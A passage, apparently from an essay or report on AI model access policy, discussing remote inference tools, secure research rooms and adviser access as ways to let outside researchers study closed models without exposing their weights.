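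| A copy of the weights | Everything | The model |

Remote tools could narrow the gap in research access between closed models and public ones. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US government, lets academics run experiments on the internals of large public models without downloading them. A developer could offer something similar for a closed model, using RAND's idea of a small set of approved functions that never return the weights. The developer would also need to cap the total output.

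Secure rooms suit the few projects that need more freedom, but they favour researchers who can spend weeks in San Francisco or London. A doctoral student in Nairobi may have a better research question but be unable to get there. Developers could pay for travel or let a local university host an approved room, although each extra site would also need guarding.

An unpaid adviser seldom needs direct access to a model. If a founder wants an adviser's opinion of an unreleased model, an employee can type the questions while the adviser watches. The adviser should still sign a confidentiality agreement, but nobody has to create an account and remember to close it.
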